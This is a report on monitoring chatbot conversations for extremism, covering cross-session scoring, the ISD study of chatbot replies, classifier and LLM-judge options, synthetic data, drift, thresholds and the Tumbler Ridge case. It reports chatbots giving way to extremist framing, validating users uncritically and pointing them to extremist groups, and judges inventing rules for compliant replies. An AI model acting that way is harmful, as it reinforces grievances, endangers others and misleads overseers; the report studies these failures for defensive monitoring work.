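Most people use a chatbot over many separate conversations. If the cumulative sum resets to zero with each new chat, it will miss anyone whose messages change over weeks. If it never resets, a novelist who spends a year on a book about a militia will probably trigger an alert. A compromise is to let the sum fade with time. With a half-life of 30 days, a sum of 0.8 would shrink to 0.4 after 30 days without messages and to 0.2 after 60.

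*Magnet* (2026) compares three ways of detecting misuse across sessions. The first checks each session separately, so it misses someone who asks for a login form in one chat and email-sending code in another. The second gives a language model the user's 20 most suspicious messages. The third, the paper's own method, lists the capabilities the chatbot's replies provided in each session and combines the lists.

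Combining lists works for tracking operational help, because someone who has learned two parts of a method still knows both a month later. Beliefs can change back, so a record that only grows would track them poorly. A selection of the 20 worst messages is also a biased sample of what somebody believes. Almost anyone who has argued about politics with a chatbot for a year could look alarming in it, particularly if it leaves out the messages in which they changed their mind.

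OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about signs of danger in earlier chats. A model writes them in rare, high-risk cases, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time to respond more carefully in later chats. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, OpenAI says safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 percent in those involving suicide or self-harm.

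OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often the model still responded badly. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain errors that could carry over into a user's later chats. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they might record that a user had threatened a mosque, but probably not that his views about Muslims had been hardening for months.

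OpenAI's help pages explain that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete what ChatGPT's ordinary memory saved from it. A reply may therefore draw on something the user said in a deleted chat, and a reviewer could mistake it for something the model introduced.

Stored memory can also make a classifier count one statement many times. Suppose the service adds the stored note "believes the council favours outsiders" to the start of every session. If the classifier scores the note at 0.5 each time and subtracts an allowance of 0.3, the note adds 0.2 to the running sum per session. After four sessions the sum reaches 0.8, even if the user has only asked for recipes since the note was stored. This assumes that the sum doesn't reset or fade, and that it leaves out the recipe requests. The classifier should score a memory once, on the date of the message it came from.

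### The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, which Dukić and colleagues published in July 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how chatbots' replies change during extremist conversations. The researchers tested ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate, and simulated three phases of radicalisation for each subject. The simulated user was curious or aggrieved but not yet extremist in the "priming" phase, held extremist views in "reinforcement", and wanted to act on them in "behavioural escalation".

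Two analysts each held a separate ten-turn conversation for every combination of chatbot, subject and phase, which produced 180 conversations and 1,800 replies. Both began with the same two prompts, then chose follow-up questions from a script or wrote their own. Both rated every reply from 1 to 5 and discussed their disagreements. A rating of 1 meant that the reply clearly rejected the harmful framing, 3 that it partly validated the framing, 4 that it clearly reinforced it, and 5 that it endorsed or assisted harm. Below, a "high-risk" reply is one that at least one analyst rated 4 or 5.

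| Chatbot | Average risk | Change from turn 1 to turn 10 | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | 4.2 | 0.0 | 162 |
| Nomi | 2.2 | +1.5 | 22 |
| Replika | 2.2 | +0.8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.9 | Graph only | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | 1.8 | +0.3 | 3 |
| Character.AI | 1.6 | Graph only | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 | +0.5 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1.3 | +0.1 | 2 |
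| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0 |

Dukić and colleagues report that average risk, excluding Arya, rose from 1.6 at the first turn to 2.1 at the tenth. The nine mainstream chatbots gave 54 high-risk replies out of about 1,620, or one in 30. Nomi changed the most. In one conversation about feminism described in *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, it gradually gave way and ended by saying "I will no longer defend feminism." Claude was the only chatbot that consistently de-escalated, and it sometimes pointed out where the conversation was heading.

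Arya was the most extreme chatbot in the study. It often added conspiracy theories that the analyst hadn't mentioned, and in one exchange about crime it told the user to "Arm your household now". Even so, it generally argued against violence and recommended legal methods. Its average risk didn't change between the first and last turns because it was already very high, so a monitor that looked only for worsening replies would miss it.

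Flagging only high-risk replies would miss a more common problem that Dukić and colleagues call "uncritical validation", where a reply affirms the user's framing without challenging it. About a fifth of mainstream replies did this. Across all ten chatbots, such replies had an average risk score of 2.6, and only about 13 percent scored 4 or 5. A series of them could reinforce a grievance over a whole conversation without any single reply standing out. A cumulative sum could help detect this pattern.

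Of the 216 high-risk replies in the study, 54 directed users to extremist groups or encouraged them to start one, as a recruiter might. Arya produced 45 of these and mainstream chatbots produced the other nine. Eight of those nine were in conversations about misogyny, where several replies pointed users towards online communities such as Men Going Their Own Way or influencers such as Andrew Tate.

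### How far to trust the figures

The analysts steered the conversations. When a reply seemed to accept a harmful claim, they could press the point with their own questions, so a chatbot that accepted such a claim early may have faced harder questions later. Part of the rise in risk could come from this pressure. The rise could still be realistic, since real users also press a chatbot that agrees with them, but the ten chatbots weren't given quite the same test. Replaying a fixed set of user messages to every chatbot would help separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the analysts' choices.

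The figures for individual turns also come from small samples. Each chatbot had 18 conversations, so its score at turn ten is an average of 18 replies. Nomi's increase is large enough to take seriously, but Grok's increase of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Nomi alone accounts for about a third of the overall mainstream increase.

It isn't entirely clear whether the rise from 1.6 to 2.1 includes Arya. The summary and a graph exclude it, but the main text refers to "all models tested". A steady rise from 1.6 to 2.1 would average about 1.85 over ten turns. That is closer to the reported average for all ten chatbots (1.9) than to the average for the mainstream ones (1.7), so the rise may include Arya. If it does, the other nine would have risen from about 1.3 to 1.9. If it doesn't, most of the increase may have come in the last few turns. Either way, risk rose by about half a point.

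The counts of escalation by mainstream chatbots conflict too. The text gives 48 such replies, but the tables by subject and by phase each add up to 25. For replies whose main label was escalation, 25 is almost certainly right, because the text's percentages for Arya work out to 138 replies, and 138 plus 25 equals the reported total of 163. The 48 may include replies with escalation as a secondary label.

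The study's matrix of how one type of reply leads to another has a more serious problem. Dukić and colleagues use it to argue that mainstream chatbots tend to drift towards accommodating the user. But each row should add up to 100 percent, and the actual totals are between 76 and 92 percent. Applying the matrix to the observed mix of mainstream replies also implies that about 28 percent of the next replies would be uncritical validation, when the observed share was 20 percent. The matrix may describe only the three companion chatbots, which validated users more often. Until the institute publishes the underlying counts, these probabilities are too unreliable to use for building or calibrating a monitor.

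Dukić and colleagues also found that average risk hardly differed between phases, at 1.8, 1.6 and 1.7. They conclude that safeguards don't respond to growing danger within a conversation. But they tested each phase in separate conversations, so this comparison can't show how a chatbot would respond to one user who moved from curiosity to planning.

Finally, the study measured the chatbots' replies and had no real users, so it can't show that Nomi would radicalise anyone or that Claude would talk anyone out of extremism.

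### What a monitor can learn from trajectories

Tracking risk across a conversation reveals more about the chatbot than about its user. A company can send the same ten messages to two versions of a model and see which one's replies become riskier by the end, without knowing what any user believes. It should look at the level of risk as well as the change, since the change was zero for both Arya and Claude and so can't distinguish them.

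A user's trajectory can show that they first approved of violence in the fortieth session, and whether the model had suggested a culprit beforehand, but not whether their beliefs changed. Rising scores may mean that a person is becoming more extreme, or that they now trust the chatbot enough to write what they have thought for years. Falling scores are just as ambiguous, because someone who has learned that hostile messages bring refusals may word them more carefully. Akpinar and colleagues, who score chatbot replies, warn against using even those scores to judge individual users.

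The log may also begin after the user has been radicalised. Jaswant Singh Chail had chosen his target and bought his crossbow before he first messaged Replika, so even a complete record of his conversations would not show how he came to want to kill the Queen.

Predicting future risk is harder than describing what has already happened. *ConVAWG* (2026) tested prediction on synthetic conversations between abusers and their victims, using earlier conversations to predict how severe the next one would be on a scale from 0 to 4. Predicting no change was often right because severity tended to stay the same between conversations, but this method can never predict the sudden jumps that an early warning should catch. Models trained for the task did better, with an F1 of 0.548 for jumps, while language models given only instructions did poorly. A monitor for extremism could likewise have high overall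 accuracy and still miss the session in which a user goes from complaining to planning an attack.

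## Recalibrating, retraining or replacing the classifier

A social-media classifier that does badly on chatbot conversations may still be useful as a rough filter. Its operator could also retrain it on chatbot text, replace it with a language model that judges conversations against a written policy, or combine a filter with such a judge. No published study seems to have compared these options on extremist chatbot conversations. The evidence below comes from extremist forum posts and from related tasks such as detecting toxic comments, so applying it to chatbots is an inference.

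| Option | Labelled chatbot conversations needed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source classifier as a filter | A couple of hundred positives, to set the threshold | Very low |
| Retrained classifier | From several hundred examples to tens of thousands | Very low |
| Filter followed by a judge | Enough to test both, including what the filter discards | Depends on how much the filter passes on |
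| Judge that reads everything | A few hundred, to check it against experts | High |

### Keeping the classifier as a filter

The easiest change is to adjust the threshold. The operator runs the classifier on some labelled conversations, picks the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95 percent of the positives, and sends everything above it to a more accurate classifier or a person. Later stages never see the conversations below the threshold, so someone should regularly read a random sample of them.

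A filter saves money only if it discards most of its input, so a source classifier that flags nearly everything, as HateBERT did on ToxicChat, isn't worth keeping.

### Retraining it

To retrain the classifier, experts label chatbot messages, and the operator trains it on some of them and tests it on the rest. Retraining brought the largest gain on ToxicChat. The main expense is the labelling, and a retrained classifier costs no more to run than the old one.

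Updating a classifier with a small batch of labelled examples can help it catch more toxic text. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity detector on online comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers. The detector caught 71 percent of the toxic examples at first, and 85 percent after an update with 800 labelled examples, chosen mainly because it was likely to get them wrong. False alarms also rose, from about 28 to 32 percent of all comments, as estimated from the published accuracy and misses.

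An update with 800 randomly chosen examples reached 82 percent, so most of the gain may come from adding new examples, however they are chosen. But the comparison is shaky, because the recall and the share of missed comments imply that 43 percent of the test comments were toxic in the random version and 55 percent in the others, although all the versions should have had the same test set.

Finding 800 useful examples of extremism is much harder because positives are so rare. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that small classifiers trained on a language model's labels did worse than those trained on human labels. They also varied more from one training run to the next, and did worst on rare categories.

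### Using a judge with a written policy

An LLM judge gets the definition of extremism as text, so the operator can change the definition without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models of this kind, which take a policy and a piece of content and return a decision with their reasoning. OpenAI says the approach works especially well when a harm is changing, when the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, or when there are too few examples to train on, and all three are true of extremism in chatbot logs.

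The results are good but uneven. OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), gives the smaller one an F1 of 79.9 percent on ToxicChat with a short handwritten prompt. When the larger model had to apply several policies at once, it got all of them right for only 46.3 percent of inputs, so a judge that applies a dozen extremism labels in one pass may often get at least one wrong. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better.

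*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared three specially trained models with six general ones at sorting terrorist attacks by type. The general models did well on bombings but very badly on some other types. Large commercial models occasionally outperformed the specially trained ones on types with only 8 or 12 training examples. Most extremism projects start with similarly few examples.

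A judge also depends on a clearly written policy. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces a small policy-reading model, requires policies clear enough that readers reach the same label without conferring. Its training data pairs content with contradictory policies, so the model can't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like. The judge prompt in *XGUARD* gives this example for its highest severity score: "Join the resistance! We are organizing a plan to take down the regime." A dissident in a dictatorship or a character in a novel could write the same thing, so a policy for chatbot logs should specify who must be speaking for a label to apply and how to treat quotations and fiction.

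The main objection to using a reasoning model is the computing power it needs. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of all computing power. For biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and has a reasoning model review only that. Such a system misses whatever either stage misses. If the small classifiers keep 90 percent of true positives and the reasoning model recognises 85 percent of those, the system finds 76.5 percent.

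A filter followed by a judge still looks like the best starting point for detecting extremism, because it needs few labels and is affordable. The operator can retrain a dedicated classifier later, once human reviewers have confirmed enough positives.

### Coded slang and what forum data still offers

Language models used as judges need help with slang. *IYKYK* provides direct evidence on extremist language, though from forums rather than chatbot conversations. Its 19.4 million posts come from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. The researchers asked seven general-purpose language models from the Gemma, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families to judge whether words were in-group language, using 3,050 words from each forum. Sociologists who study these groups had already labelled the words.

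The best model, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 80.0 percent on Incels and 64.4 percent on Stormfront. The gap is misleading because 1,401 of the Incels words were in-group language, compared with only 399 of the Stormfront words. Labelling every word as in-group language would score about 63 percent on Incels and 23 percent on Stormfront, so Llama improved on that baseline far more for Stormfront. Many Incels words also contain telltale parts such as "-cel" or "-maxx". Without those, the best score on Incels fell to 71.0 percent.

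A model can recognise a term as slang but misinterpret it. One Incels post described a film about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER". "Roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama interpreted "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as extreme distress or rage. A judge that made this mistake could miss a threat.

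Llama defined terms much more accurately when it was given example posts. Experts marked 44.7 percent of its definitions of Incels terms correct when it had no context, and 90.3 percent when it had full instructions and ten posts that used the term. Ten posts raised the figure to only 73.5 percent for Stormfront, where many terms are acronyms or symbols that context can't explain. Examples can also be misleading, as with "Apache", a transphobic meme for which all ten sample posts were about helicopters.

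A chatbot log will rarely contain ten uses of the same obscure word, so the operator would have to supply a glossary with examples from forums. Building that glossary may be the best remaining use of social-media data.

Unlabelled forum posts can also improve a small classifier. Researchers took XLM-T, a model already trained on social media, and trained it further on about nine million posts from each forum by having it predict hidden words. They then trained and tested it on COUNTER, a dataset of mostly jihadist and far-right texts. Incel posts produced the largest gain in rating how radical a text was, although they have little to do with either ideology. They raised the model's score, averaged over the categories, by 5.2 points, from 56.9 to 62.1 percent. Eleven of the twelve adapted versions also got better at rating how urgently a text needed intervention, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. These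 gains are untested on chatbot text, but the extra training is inexpensive and could come before retraining on labelled conversations.

Social media also has examples of narratives and rare ideologies that other collections lack. In a 2026 competition on toxic messages, one team had only 24 real training examples of extremism and added 100 synthetic ones (*ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, 2026). Extremist forums, by contrast, have millions of posts. But if a classifier's extremist examples all come from forums and its non-extremist examples all come from chatbots, it might only learn to tell the two sources apart.

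### Checking a judge against experts

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical way to decide whether a model can replace human coders. *LEXam* (2025) applied it to the grading of law exams, with three experts and 50 answers. The steps are:

1. The experts and the judge score the same items independently.
2. The testers set one expert aside and check, item by item, whether the judge or that expert comes closer to the average of the others.
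3. They repeat this for every expert, and use a significance test to decide whether the judge beat each one.
4. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The judge for the law exams beat all three. Fifty random chatbot conversations might contain no extremism at all, so the sample needs plenty of examples of each label, and each label needs its own test. In one set of results for rating summaries, GPT-4o beat every human annotator on coherence and none on consistency, even though its consistency scores correlated better with the annotators' scores than its coherence scores did (0.62 against 0.47).

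Comparing two judges with each other is a poor substitute for this test. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) simulated 800 conversations between users and one of eight chatbots. Most of the users grew more attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 scored every reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user). The two judges' overall scores for the conversations had a rank correlation of 0.80, and they put the eight chatbots in almost the same order (0.98).

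Yet the two judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, each testing whether a particular kind of pressure from the user had made a chatbot's replies significantly worse. On 7 of the 24, they disagreed about the direction of the effect. This happened because they used the scale differently. Claude gave a 0 to 52.4 percent of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 8.9 percent and a 1 to most of the others. A company that flagged every reply scoring 1 or more would flag 48 percent of replies with Claude as the judge and 91 percent with GPT-5.2.

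The correlation of 0.80 also overstates how well the two judges agree, because it mostly reflects large differences between chatbots. Within a single chatbot's conversations, the correlation averaged 0.47. Singh and colleagues had no human ratings, so they can't say which judge was right. Anyone who replaces one judge with another should set a new threshold and repeat the comparison with experts, even if the two judges' rankings agree closely.

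Judges also make different mistakes on compliant replies than on violations. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if customer-service agents had followed their instructions. GPT-5 judged roughly 92 percent of compliant replies correctly but caught only 78 to 84 percent of violations. When it erred, it tended to invent rules for compliant replies and to accept violations that superficially resembled what the rules required. Ordinary violations are probably easier to catch, since *COMPLIBENCH* selected ones that an automated judge had missed.

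### Synthetic training conversations

Yang and colleagues trained a model much smaller than GPT-5 on 1,400 synthetic airline examples, and it got more whole conversations right than GPT-5 in all three industries they tested. But the test conversations came from the same generator as the training examples, so the small model may have benefited from having been trained on that generator's style.

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a way to produce such data and applies it to cybersecurity and chemical harm. A model without the usual refusals was given a written policy and generated 10 users and 200 situations, half of which the policy would block. It then wrote 15 exchanges for each combination of user, situation and verdict. After grading and filtering, 46,623 exchanges remained. The users were deliberately ambiguous so that the persona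 alone wouldn't reveal the label. For extremism, a lonely history student would be a better persona than a man with a swastika tattoo.

Simulated users don't write like real ones. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, gave simulators the same tasks that real users had brought to chatbots. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102. Most simulators also made fewer errors, disclosed more about themselves and often expressed joy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more polite and less accusatory than real ones. Blame and anger matter a great deal in detecting extremism, so a classifier trained on simulated users might not recognise extremism in a real user who is curt and furious.

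Synthetic hostile text can also be repetitive. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025), one model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human-written data.

These differences in style are hard to remove. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven chatbot datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. In tests on pairs of datasets, matching the conversations by topic, task and length lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. Simulated users also reproduced the signature of the dataset they had learned from.

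An operator can run the same check by training a classifier to separate real harmless conversations from synthetic ones. If the classifier can do this easily, the synthetic text has a style of its own. Using several generators should help. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports a gain from this kind of variety in synthetic hate speech, but it tests its detectors only on outside benchmarks and warns against replacing human writing with synthetic data. The final test for chatbot logs should also use real conversations.

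### Drift and re-testing

A classifier that passes its tests can still fail later because extremists' slang changes, and general measures of change in the text may not reveal this. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, on later comments from the same source, attacks on identity groups had become more common and the detector was missing more toxic comments, but the measure of overall change in the text was only 0.08, well below the alarm level of 0.30. With DynaHate, the measure reached 0.28, still just under the alarm level, while the share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 13 percentage points. A lower alarm level would have caught the second case but probably not the first. People have to label fresh samples to find such misses reliably.

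The data can also shift when the company updates the chatbot, even if its users stay the same. Suppose a new version asks more follow-up questions. Users will send more short answers such as "yes, all of them", and their scores may change although their beliefs haven't. A classifier that also reads the chatbot's replies is even more sensitive to updates. When Suh and Chang included the replies in their classifier's input, its accuracy at telling three datasets apart rose from 72.5 to 94.2 percent, so the replies contain many clues about where a conversation came from.

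Some classifiers also depend on embeddings from another model, and fail if someone replaces that model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added noise to the embeddings behind a toxicity classifier. Its AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance level, but its average confidence fell by only 14 percent. They describe the noise as about 2 percent of an embedding's length, but by their formula, random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers adds up to about 60 percent of that length. The noise was also artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a real update would do. Their advice to retrain and re-test after every change to the underlying model is still sensible, as is their warning that a failing classifier can remain confident.

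The schedule below is a proposal, and no study has established the best intervals.

| When | What to test | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | The share of conversations flagged, for each chatbot version | A jump on the day of a release | Compare the versions on the same user messages |
| Before a chatbot update | Fixed user messages, sent to the old and new versions | Scores for the replies change, but human coders see no matching change | Set a new threshold, or retrain with the new replies |
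| When the classifier, judge, policy or embedding model changes | A frozen set of expert-labelled conversations | More disagreement with the experts' labels | Repeat the full expert check before using it |
| Every month | Terms that have recently spread on extremist forums | The judge defines them wrongly | Add them to the glossary with example posts |
| Every three months | New conversations from across the score range, labelled by experts and split by ideology | Recall falls for any ideology | Retrain, using the missed conversations |
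| After an attack or the appearance of a new movement | Messages that praise it, and messages that discuss the news | Missed praise, or many flags on people discussing the news | Revise the policy and its examples |

Operators don't always need to retrain a classifier to handle new slang. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) compares new content with a library of labelled cases and chooses a label by a vote among the closest matches, so moderators can change its decisions by editing the library. An operator could add a new coded phrase to the library on the day an expert explains it.

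## Setting thresholds, reviewing flags and deciding whether to act

Most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it passes all its tests, because very few chatbot users are extremists. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Nobody has measured how many of them are seriously considering violence for an extremist cause, but suppose it is 1 in 100,000, or 12,000 people.

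Suppose also that a classifier has a recall of 90 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 10,800 people and wrongly flag about 12 million, a precision of 0.09 percent. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, one week's flags would take them about a million hours, or the full-time work of about 25,000 people.

A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. If it has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it keeps 8,640 of the correct flags and about 12,000 of the wrong ones. Precision rises to about 42 percent, and 43 reviewers could read everything that remains. But the two checks together miss 3,360 of the 12,000 people.

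The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Dividing a check's recall by its false-positive rate gives its *likelihood ratio*, the number by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone is truly positive. The ratio is 90 for the classifier and 800 for the second check, so if the two make their errors independently, the odds after both are

(1 / 99,999) × 90 × 800 ≈ 0.72,

and odds of 0.72 are a probability of 0.72 / 1.72, or 42 percent. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

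| Base rate | Truly positive users | Precision after the classifier | Precision after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 8.3% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 0.09% | 42% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.0009% | 0.7% |

The same two checks could therefore be excellent at finding people with extremist opinions but very poor at finding people who will attack someone. The bottom row may be more accurate for attackers, because ICCT has counted so few plots.

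### Checks that share their mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which they rarely do because both use the same text. If a classifier wrongly flags a novelist's recruitment scene, a language-model judge is much more likely to flag that scene than an ordinary message. If the second check confirms 10 percent of the classifier's false positives instead of 0.1 percent, precision falls from 42 percent to 0.7 percent.

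*Beyond the pale* gives an example with measurements, though from web documents rather than chats. The researchers used Google's Gemma 4 to search 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, applying three definitions of extremism one at a time. The UK government's definition concerns ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that attack rights or democracy. Schmid's lists typical traits of extremist groups, and Berger's centres on the belief that one's own group needs hostile action against another to survive. GPT-4o mini then rechecked the flagged documents, and for each definition an expert on extremism read ten of the texts that both models had flagged.

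| Definition | Flagged by Gemma 4 | Kept by GPT-4o mini | Extremist, out of the ten the expert read |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | 195 | 150 | 5 |
| Schmid | 205 | 157 | 3 |
| Berger | 301 | 176 | 2 |

Two models had agreed on all 30 texts, but the expert judged 10 of them extremist, a precision of 33 percent. With so few texts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 51 percent. Another six texts were hate speech without an extremist narrative, which some operators would also want to find.

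These figures give a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o mini accepted Gemma 4's mistakes. Under the UK definition, if half of the 150 surviving texts were wrong, GPT-4o mini accepted 75 mistakes. Even if all 45 texts it rejected were mistakes, it still accepted at least 60 percent of Gemma 4's mistakes. It was more lenient because it applied all three definitions at once, and an estimate based on ten texts could be very inaccurate. But in the ChatGPT example, a second check that accepted 60 percent of the mistakes would raise precision only from 0.09 to 0.12 percent.

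A second check is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes if it uses different evidence. For example, a classifier that scores single messages could pass its flags to a judge that has access to earlier sessions and to what the user asked the model to do with the text. Human reviewers can also repeat a classifier's mistakes, especially if they see its score before they read the conversation. In either case, testers should measure the second check's false-positive rate on harmless conversations that the first check flagged, because a rate measured on random conversations will be far too low.

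### Who gets flagged by mistake

Of the other 14 texts in the expert's sample, four were news articles about extremism or terrorism, and one argued against extremism and polarisation. Four were hateful or partisan discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world, and the expert couldn't tell whether they were extremist without knowing the local context. A reviewer in California would often have the same difficulty. Another four were violent or highly partisan but contained no extremist narratives, and the last made extreme ideas sound normal.

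No text in the sample contained a jihadist narrative, so the study can't show how often such a filter wrongly flags religious writing by Muslims. Nobody seems to have published wrongful-flag rates by religion for an extremism classifier on chatbot logs. These errors may well be a problem, because many of the social-media datasets compare jihadist posts with posts by general users, and a classifier trained on them can learn to treat Arabic religious phrases alone as a warning sign.

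The evidence on dialect comes from hate-speech detection, a related task. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. The human coders' labels already contained this bias, and the classifiers learned it. An extremism dataset labelled in the same way could also be biased.

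An overall false-positive rate hides differences between groups. Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of users, and the classifier wrongly flags 20 percent of its members but only 0.8 percent of everyone else. The overall rate would be about 1 percent, but members of that group would receive about one in five of the wrongful flags.

A classifier will also wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, so its mistakes will fall on far fewer users than if they were random. If a random 1 percent of harmless users were flagged each week, about 41 percent of them would have at least one flag within a year. A historian of fascism, however, may trigger the classifier every week of term, and a company that counts past flags as evidence will find her more suspicious each time.

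Human review catches some wrongful flags. Reviewers of the delusion logs, for example, confirmed only 82 of 133 flags for violent thoughts. But review also means strangers read more private conversations, so a company can't treat a wrongful flag as harmless just because a person will check it.

### A threshold for each response

A company doesn't need one threshold for everything. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is truly positive, *B* the average benefit of a response when the flag is right, and *H* the harm when it is wrong. The response does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

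*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If an unnecessary helpline message does 1 unit of harm and a necessary one does 50 units of good, the message is worth sending whenever the probability that it is necessary is above about 2 percent.

For police referral the numbers are much harder to choose. If preventing one attack is judged to be worth 1,000 wrongful police visits, and a visit to a real attacker always prevents the attack, the threshold is 0.1 percent. If a visit works only one time in ten, *B* is 100 and the threshold is about 1 percent. But if every flag had a 1 percent chance of being correct, reaching the 8,640 true positives in the earlier example would require about 855,000 wrongful visits every week. Police forces would not have enough officers to act on every flag that passed the threshold.

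The formula also leaves out the harm to people who were never flagged but who stop talking honestly to a chatbot because they fear being reported. It requires the probability that a conversation is truly positive, which is different from a classifier's score. When positives are this rare, a conversation that scores 0.9 may have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being truly positive. A company can estimate this probability by having people label a sample of conversations at each level of the score.

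### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Standard reported eight people killed and 27 injured. This is the best-documented case of a chatbot company finding a dangerous user and deciding what to do. Public accounts describe violent conversations but no ideology, so the case isn't direct evidence about extremism.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's side in a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 an automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

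The letter doesn't describe the messages. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the messages described gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, adds that some employees wanted to contact the police but that the company's leaders decided against it. It also quotes OpenAI's concern that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

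OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and passed it to the police as well.

There were at least two failures here, and they need different remedies, though people often describe them as one. The automated system flagged the first account, whose user later killed people, and the case reached human reviewers, so a more sensitive classifier would have changed nothing. The company failed to refer the case, and the cause may have been the rule itself, not a mistake in applying it. The attack came seven or eight months later, so even a reviewer who knew the exact date in June might have said it wasn't imminent.

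OpenAI failed to recognise a returning user when the shooter opened a second account, which is a different kind of detection failure from a classifier missing a hostile message. O'Leary doesn't say when the shooter opened the account or what it contained, so it is unclear from the letter whether a content classifier should have flagged it too.

The referral decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, because reviewers see many people who write about shooting someone and never do it. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned in the same period and what happened to their users. OpenAI has not published this information.

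### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria some months before the letter, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Under the new criteria, a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary said OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

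The change to the criteria addresses what went wrong in June, whereas a review of the automated thresholds does not. But showing that the new rule would catch the one well-known case is a weak test, because almost any looser rule would catch it too. The number of other people who would be reported to the police under the new rule matters more. A company could estimate it by applying the old and new criteria to a random sample of past cases, with names removed and outsiders counting the results.

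Other promises are harder to confirm. After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, Solomon said the company would report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders, according to CKOM. He also said it would recheck cases it had already flagged. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when asked. In meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), Solomon said that by 10 April Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. Altman apologised to the town later that month.

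OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process as of the end of April. Tools including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag accounts or conversations. Trained reviewers read each flagged item with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of earlier behaviour. They can dismiss it, treat it as a violation or pass it on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

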